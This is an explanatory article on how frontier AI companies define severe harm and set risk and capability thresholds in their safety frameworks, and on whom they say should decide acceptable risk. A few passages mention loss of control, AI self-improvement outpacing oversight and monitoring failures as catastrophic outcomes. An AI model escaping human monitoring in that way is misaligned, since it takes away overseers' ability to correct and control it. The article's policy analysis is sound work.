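# How AI companies set severity thresholds while saying that others should decide them

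## Severity, risk and capability: three kinds of threshold

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Depending on the finding, the company may tighten security around the model, restrict how people use it, or withhold it.

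By late 2026 companies were making these choices in practice. In *Path to Astra*, announced on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its model Astra as "Critical" for cyberattack, the higher of the company's two danger levels. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

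Each company made that decision itself. Yet many developers also say that governments, outside experts or society at large should decide how much harm and risk is acceptable. How much the developers would hand over depends on which decisions they mean, because a phrase like "safety threshold" covers several, and different people could make each of them.

### A dam with three lines

Suppose a company owns a dam above a town. It might define a catastrophe as any failure that kills more than 100 people. This is a severity definition, which sorts outcomes by size regardless of how often they happen. If the company adds that the chance of such a failure must stay below one in 10,000 a year, it has set a risk threshold, which combines a size of harm with a likelihood. It might also tell its staff to open the spillways whenever the reservoir rises above a mark painted at 40 metres. Staff can check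 the mark at any hour without having to estimate deaths or probabilities.

A capability threshold is the AI counterpart of the painted mark. It describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. One common example is the ability to give a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon.

Hydrologists can calculate how a dam's chance of failure grows with the water level, and so where the mark must go to keep the yearly risk under one in 10,000. But they can't determine from hydrology whether that risk is low enough. The townspeople may disagree about that with the farmers who want the water, and the owner has a financial interest in the answer.

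Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the same distinction for AI models. Aviation and nuclear regulators write risk thresholds as numbers, but the three researchers found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies had capability thresholds instead. There is a practical reason for that. Evaluators can test what a model does, whereas estimates of the risk it poses are still highly unreliable: there are few past incidents to learn from, and most estimates have to lean on modelling and expert opinion. Capability therefore serves as a proxy for risk, as Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, also describes it. (The vocabulary in the field is loose. OpenAI's first framework used the name "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds.)

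Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. The two kinds of threshold are linked by a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk threshold lets a model add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that the model's uplift, the amount it adds to each group's chance of success beyond what the group's existing tools provide, is *d*. For small values of *d*, the added risk is about 20 × *d*, so *d* must stay below one in 200,000. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting any help, the residual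 risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) falls to about 2 × *d*, and the developer can tolerate ten times as much uplift, one in 20,000. The capability threshold should then be set at the level of skill that testers think would produce that much uplift.

The same calculation can be done in reverse. A company that sets a capability threshold without stating a risk threshold has still accepted some yearly risk, but has not worked out how much. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. With enough attackers, the threshold could also be too lax. An outsider who sees only the capability threshold cannot tell whether it is too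 strict or too lax.

### From "severe harm is unacceptable" to "this model may not be released"

Hardly anyone disputes that severe harm is unacceptable, and the statement settles nothing about a particular model. To get from one to the other, somebody has to decide:

1. which harms count (deaths, financial loss, an AI system outside human control);
2. how large a harm must be to count as severe;
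3. how likely a harm of that size may be;
4. which capability signals that the risk has grown too high;
5. who rules that a given model has that capability;
6. which safeguards suffice for release anyway.

Choosing the harms, their size and their tolerable likelihood requires value judgments. Evidence helps, but two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether to run a one-in-10,000 risk for the sake of faster medical research. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. These trade-offs depend on older questions, such as what value to put on a human life or on future generations.

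Accounting choices also affect how much risk a company counts. If it counts only harm that occurs within 12 months, it leaves out harm from a weapons project that takes several years. The choice of baseline matters more. A developer may count only its marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. This will usually be smaller than the risk measured against a world with no such models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company also allows for the models it expects its competitors to release, each may behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

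Linking a capability to a harm is mostly factual work. Biologists and security specialists can study at which steps of an attack most people fail, and whether a model helps with those steps. Someone still has to make a value judgment about the safety margin, which is how far below the estimated danger point to set the threshold.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold should also be a question of fact. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) recommended thresholds specific and testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Actual thresholds have often been worded less precisely. Pistillo cites "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI's early framework, a phrase that observers could reasonably interpret differently. When the wording is this vague, whoever judges the model also decides how much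 risk to accept, so choosing that person becomes more a question of authority than of expertise.

Assessing safeguards also requires both kinds of judgment. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough again means judging what likelihood of harm is tolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states its standard in words rather than numbers. The company deploys a model at its "High" level only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

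Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds. They also note that companies already do so implicitly each time they decide to build or release a model.

### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, proposed that each developer specify what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. It said a good policy has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

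METR used biological weapons as its example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to make sure that users could not get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. The developer would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally, if it could not reliably prevent misuse. If security was inadequate, it would also have to stop developing further models of that kind until security improved. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only if the dangerous capability appeared.

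METR left the companies to write the first draft of the limits, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It edited this passage in October 2023 after readers worried that it was suggesting otherwise. METR also said that a developer might, in some scenarios, continue working if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other ways of preventing that progress, and told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

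Anthropic had adopted the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR's post. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling models or delay deploying them whenever their capabilities exceed the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

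The British government's *Emerging Processes*, prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, came between the first two. It advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. But the government mandated none of this, and it deferred to the companies on the choice among the practices, writing that "organisations themselves will be best placed to determine their applicability".

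### What the companies agreed in Seoul

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Under the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If a company cannot keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it promises "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all.

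The text is vague about whose views should count. Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, but it does not define "trusted actors" or specify who judges what is appropriate. A company based in California could therefore satisfy the clause without consulting any other country where people use its models, and arguably without consulting the US government. The clause also gives those consulted no vote or veto.

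Under other, more demanding passages, thresholds should align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined, and companies should explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Only the last commitment mentions the general public. Under it, companies explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involved none of these groups could comply by saying so.

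The Seoul text also allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. So a company can meet the commitment with capability thresholds alone, without ever stating what likelihood of disaster it accepts.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) noted in a footnote that there was still no consensus on, or clear method for, determining an "acceptable level" of risk.

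### The frameworks in December 2026

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By the end of 2025 twelve of them had published a framework. Six had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

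The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies. The table gives its findings on the three elements most closely related to the decision to hold a model back.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
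| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | yes | yes | no |
| Magic | yes | no | yes |
| Naver | no | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | no | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | no |

Several of these texts have since changed. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4. The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still version 2, of 15 April 2025, and the company applied that framework to Astra in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was redrafting it. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework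 to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by July, so all three frameworks may have changed since then. The institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, complained that the new texts sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve companies, had already found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had complied. A company that adopted all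 of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Some developers now want more outside scrutiny. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies. An auditor can check a model against a threshold only after someone has set it. At which of the six steps, if any, does someone outside the company decide?

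## What companies say about who should decide

Most of what AI companies have written about who should decide acceptable risk is narrower than the common summary, "society should decide." OpenAI has come closest to that position, in 2023 and again in November 2026. Anthropic has asked for third parties, and later governments, to judge individual models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called for a discussion.

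The companies give four reasons for deferring, sometimes several at once, and each disclaims something different.

| Reason | What is missing, on the company's account | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | the right to choose on everyone's behalf | a public decision |
| Knowledge | reliable estimates of the risk | better measurement |
| Information | outsiders' knowledge of what the company knows | disclosure |
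| Collective action | control over other developers | rules that apply to all of them |

Once risk estimates improve, a company could take the decision back if it deferred because nobody could yet estimate the risk, but not if it deferred because the choice belongs to the public.

### Legitimacy: whose choice it is

The plainest statement of this kind is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which is about AI far more capable than people. OpenAI wrote that people everywhere should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults for AI systems". It said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, but planned to experiment. It also wanted strong public oversight of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems.

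"Bounds and defaults" most naturally means what an AI system will refuse to do for anyone and what it does when a user has changed no settings. The public could decide all of that without deciding how likely a disaster is allowed to be. The remark about deployment comes closer to a risk threshold, but oversight gives the public less power than making the decision would, since an overseer may only review a choice the company has already made.

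OpenAI's call for a special public decision applies only to AI above some level of capability, and OpenAI itself placed existing systems below that level. It judged that the risks of the AI of 2023 felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, of November 2025, drew a similar line, arguing that almost all uses of AI at around the current level should face minimal additional regulation.

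OpenAI and Anthropic have decided for themselves whether to build AI, and they invite others to help decide how. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, of February 2023, rules out a permanent halt as neither possible nor desirable, then says that society and the developers of artificial general intelligence together "have to figure out how to get it right". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

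In the more recent *Introducing AI Futures*, written after the Hugging Face breach of 2026, OpenAI justifies deferring to others by arguing that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest. "No one company or oligopoly", it writes, should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society". On this argument, even a company that estimated every risk correctly should not choose for everybody, nor should a handful of companies that agreed on the answer among themselves.

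### Knowledge: the Forum's brief

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a five-page brief dated 7 February 2025, sets out the Forum's position on thresholds.

The Forum accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to what happens in society. But it considers them too hard to use at present, because there are few past incidents to study, AI may fail in ways nobody has seen, and much depends on how people use the models. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the easiest thing to measure. But a developer with better methods can reach a dangerous capability with less compute, so the Forum would use it only as a first filter. It calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds.

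All of that concerns what is known about the risk, and it would no longer apply if someone found a reliable way to estimate it. The Forum also writes that setting risk thresholds will mean arguing over hard value judgments. It wants a "multilateral" discussion to come first, with participants from every stage of the AI lifecycle, and better data would not remove the need for one.

The word "multilateral" doesn't make clear who would take part. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum gives developers, deployers and regulators as examples of actors across the lifecycle. Regulators might represent the public, but the examples don't include the people exposed to the risk. The Forum also doesn't say who would set the threshold after the discussion.

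Companies have already adopted capability thresholds, which rely on a judgment about what is unacceptable, but they have put off discussing that judgment.

The Forum cites Meta's policy of 3 February 2025 in describing a fourth kind of threshold, based on outcomes. The developer lists the outcomes it regards as intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Until someone else supplies the list, a company that uses this approach decides for itself which harms count.

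### Information: reporting so that others can judge

Amodei says Anthropic's founding strategy included sharing detailed analyses of risk with the public to "improve the quality of societal oversight". The company now does this under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. It publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

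A Risk Report covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk there is overall. It also gives the company's reasoning on whether the risks of training or deploying the models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Anthropic makes that value judgment itself. Readers can criticise it or cite it in support of a new law, but publication alone gives them no power to reverse it, so of the four reasons, this one requires a company to give up the least control over the decision.

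By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive no longer thought disclosure was sufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalled that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which kept options open and gave the world a better view of what was coming. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." He worried about speed, because Congress can take several years to act and he thought AI might need only a year or two to become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

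Wheatley (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block*, that Amodei had gone beyond reporting and proposed that governments be able to block AI systems they consider dangerous. Under a transparency law, an official who reads a company's risk assessment and finds the risk too high can only object, whereas a power to block would let the official overrule the company.

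### Collective action: what one company will not promise alone

An AI developer controls only part of the total risk, like one of several owners with dams above the same town. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the most careful developer stops, the total falls from four in 10,000 to three. If its customers then move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the total may climb back to four or higher.

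Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it changed the policy because, if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

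In the policy, Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", although it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. One recommendation concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A developer of such a model should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with it. Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its existing protections. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, citing attackers who keep adapting.

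Anthropic has published its view of where the line should be, but it declines to promise that it will hold that line alone. This falls well short of saying that the choice belongs to the public.

In the same policy, Anthropic also defers to others because of what it does not yet know. It writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. So it asks developers for arguments rather than fixed test results. It acknowledges that this creates a difficulty, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine who has to make such arguments and "which such arguments are adequate". National regulators could do this, ideally with similar standards of evidence in different countries. Until they do,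 auditors or standards bodies might do it by voluntary agreement.

Such a third party would take over the sixth decision, whether the safeguards suffice, and probably much of the fifth, whether a model has the capability in question. It might also make the third, what the risk threshold should be. The recommendation on weapons gives no number for "significantly more likely", so the third party would be setting a threshold case by case, perhaps without writing it down.

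### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom and called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. One of the three steps Amodei proposed was for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. The others were evaluators inside the companies and coordination between the United States and China.

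The second part, dated 30 November, turns this into an outline for a law. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, the public can't decide just once whether to accept the risk, because it changes with the companies' conduct, and someone has to keep checking that conduct. Four of his five principles provide for checks or delays while development continues.

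Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government or licensed third parties, with power to block both releases and internal training;
- outside evaluators with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervision;
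- a waiting period before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up.

The waiting period shows how the collective-action reason works in practice. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own, as an experiment. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Amodei called that a substantial delay in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would lose much less ground under a rule that held back every competitor equally, so it can ask for a longer wait than it imposes on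 itself.

Amodei does not want any single authority to make the final decision. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also argues that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. After harm had occurred, a court could still find that a company had failed to take reasonable care, even though its model had passed every required test. In November 2025, OpenAI took a different position on which public authorities should decide, at least for AI at the level of that time. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that such systems should not have to face "a 50-state patchwork".

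Anthropic has also suggested some numbers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with offering a test that a court can enforce, but asks who should "hold the pen". Under the bill, a judge would rule on each model using a definition of severity that Anthropic had drafted and Congress had passed.

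According to Parekh, four rival executives backed the September plan within hours: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. The plan included joint government by democracies and industry, so Hassabis and Nadella have at least endorsed a public role in setting the pace. Backing the plan did not commit them to a view on how much harm is acceptable or who should decide that. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman on a "humanist superintelligence" that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity". People who share that purpose could still disagree about who sets the limits.

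### Altman and Brockman's shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They treat this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They see more good in competition than Amodei's September essay might suggest, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

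They put forward two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

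Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on these limits so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. Anthropic gives the same collective-action reason. Altman and Brockman point to OpenAI's pause in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and incident reporting "for better collective action" on 21 September.

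They suggest measuring perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to each correct next word. A model that always gave the correct word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were picking at random from eight words. A better model scores lower on the same text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

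Perplexity avoids the Forum's main objection to compute thresholds because it measures the finished model, not the resources that went into it. A developer could not stay under the limit by training more efficiently. But the score reflects all subjects together, so it cannot show by itself whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Somebody would still have to work out which scores correspond to which dangers. Because the limits are supposed to be relative to people, somebody would also have to judge how far ahead of people a given score puts a model.

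Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Downes calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That description is fair until someone sets the first threshold, but it is harsh on the second principle, under which a developer would have to stop at a threshold until it could demonstrate its safeguards.

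The two executives come closer than anyone else discussed here to saying that society should set the limit. By Constantin's account, they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they also ask the developers to agree on the limits. If the developers chose the number among themselves, a few companies would be settling a matter that OpenAI, in its argument about oligopoly, says no such group should control. Altman had suggested an alternative in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Standards that governments adopted could more plausibly be called society's decision, even if the developers had supplied the measure.

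## How company frameworks define severe harm

The companies have already had to decide which harms their safety frameworks cover, regardless of who eventually sets the limits that Altman and Brockman want. OpenAI uses figures to define severe harm, while most of the other large developers describe it in words. Google DeepMind does not define "severe", the central term in its framework.

### OpenAI's two sets of figures

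Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm, in a footnote on its first page, as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Read literally, the plurals mean at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. The trial version of December 2023 had the same range for economic damage but gave no number of people, referring only to severe harm or death to "many individuals".

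The threshold is much lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own evolving practices, which sometimes go beyond the law. On severity, though, the company's own definition is narrower than the legal one, requiring at least 40 times as many casualties or 200 times as much financial damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would meet the legal threshold but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

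The upper two biological thresholds are almost word for word the same in the two documents, although a lower severity bar might be expected to bring lower capability thresholds. In each document, the first of the two describes a model that can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI could reply that such a model might enable attacks of either size, so the same threshold works for both. Even so, nobody could work out OpenAI's severity figure from its thresholds, or the thresholds from the figure.

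### Definitions in words

Anthropic says it uses the "plain meaning" of "catastrophic risk" to refer to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition and addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Its own policy therefore has no general numerical threshold, although Anthropic drafted a bill that set one at 50 deaths.

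Anthropic is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold covers those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Official counts put deaths from the pandemic at about seven million. If Anthropic means deaths, its threshold is more than 3,000 times the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands". But it doesn't say which consequences it means, and a pathogen that killed far fewer people but closed schools and borders for a year might also qualify. Anthropic makes no such comparison in its separate threshold for known weapons, which refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

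The glossary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines thresholds, evaluations and safety cases, but not "severe". In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". Before external deployment, a model that reaches one of the upper thresholds needs a safety case, which is an argument others can assess that the risk is now acceptable, while a model in the lower tier needs only an assessment of the residual risk. Outsiders can't tell how many deaths, or how much damage, would make a harm severe rather than significant.

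Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes as those with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity". Some of the particular outcomes it lists sound much smaller. Its cyber outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and in one scenario an attacker might hold a single company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property, which would be a disaster for the company but hardly for humanity. Either the general definition overstates the bar or Meta's staff are supposed to read "significant" in light of it.

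xAI used to have a number. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, and again in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, the company focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) noted these figures when it assessed the company that November. At the end of December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) brought in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains no figure for deaths or money. xAI now writes of "severe or systemic harm" that may affect public health, safety, public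 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risks to national security and "at-scale" risks to public safety, but doesn't specify the scale. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines its critical thresholds as capabilities that could cause "significant harm to the public if misused". In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to an international questionnaire, Amazon had to explain how it defines unreasonable risks. It pointed to the same thresholds, so that definition also depends on the phrase "significant harm".

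At the end of 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve developers, none of them from mainland China, so the table below has no Chinese entry.

| Framework | Wording | Number | Unit | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "severe harm" | thousands, or hundreds of billions | people dead or gravely injured, or dollars of economic damage | OpenAI's own choice |
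| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "severe harm" | more than 50, or 1 billion | fatalities, or dollars of property damage or losses, in one incident | follows California's law |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI" | none in general | COVID-19's consequences, for novel weapons only | Anthropic's own comparison |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "severe harm", undefined | none | none | none |
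| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" | none | none | none |
| xAI, June 2026 | "severe or systemic harm" | none | none | none |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "at-scale public safety risks" | none | none | none |
| Amazon | "significant harm to the public" | none in the definition | none | none |

### What a number allows and what a word allows

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network, and 300 patients die. The attack falls below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but above the one in its legal document. It would also have met xAI's old numerical threshold, if xAI accepted that the criminals were cyberterrorists. Anyone can work this out from the published texts, but Meta would have to decide whether 300 deaths are "large-scale casualties", and Google DeepMind whether they are severe or only significant.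 Careful people could disagree about either question, and each company could change its answer from one year to the next without changing its text.

A number also makes changes easier to see. Anyone comparing xAI's frameworks can tell that the current one omits the earlier figure of a hundred deaths. But Microsoft could start requiring more deaths before it calls a risk "at-scale" without changing the wording of its framework.

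Verbal definitions work better than numerical thresholds for harms that nobody can sensibly count in advance, such as Anthropic's example of destabilised global systems. Loss of control over an AI system is another such harm, and Meta explains the difficulty most clearly. It writes that many of the eventual harms may not be reasonably foreseeable. It therefore treats the failure of certain controls, such as losing the ability to monitor what a system is doing, as the catastrophic outcome in itself, and assumes that catastrophic harm would follow sooner or later. A threshold of 1,000 deaths would not help someone decide whether a monitoring failure is serious enough.

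OpenAI has the same problem even though it sets a numerical threshold. One of the three kinds of capability it tracks most closely is AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes the danger as new capabilities and risks arriving faster than its oversight can handle, and does not translate this into thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, which might do enormous damage without killing anyone.

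The figures are also less precise than they look. Companies apply them to hypothetical attacks, and no threat model can reliably distinguish an attack that would kill 900 people from one that would kill 2,000. At best, staff can learn from a figure which order of magnitude to worry about, which is still more than they can learn from the word "significant".

### How to count the harm

Even a definition with a number needs rules for counting. Suppose an attacker releases a nerve agent that kills 20 people and gravely injures 3,000. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts grave injuries together with deaths, so the attack exceeds its bar. The legal document has a far lower bar but mentions only fatalities, and 20 is fewer than 50. xAI's former figure also counted only deaths. (The cost of the attack might still bring it within either definition.)

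California's definition covers "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, so it is broader than OpenAI's version, which leaves out the injured. The difference may not matter legally, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. But an employee who relied on the fatality figure would apply the wrong test.

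It is also unclear whether deaths should be counted per event or added up across events. OpenAI's legal document specifies a single incident, so a hundred separate attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet its threshold, despite causing 4,000 deaths in total. The Preparedness Framework doesn't specify whether the thousands of deaths it describes must occur in one event. But for OpenAI to track a capability most closely, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other criteria, which favours sudden disasters over slow ones. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria.

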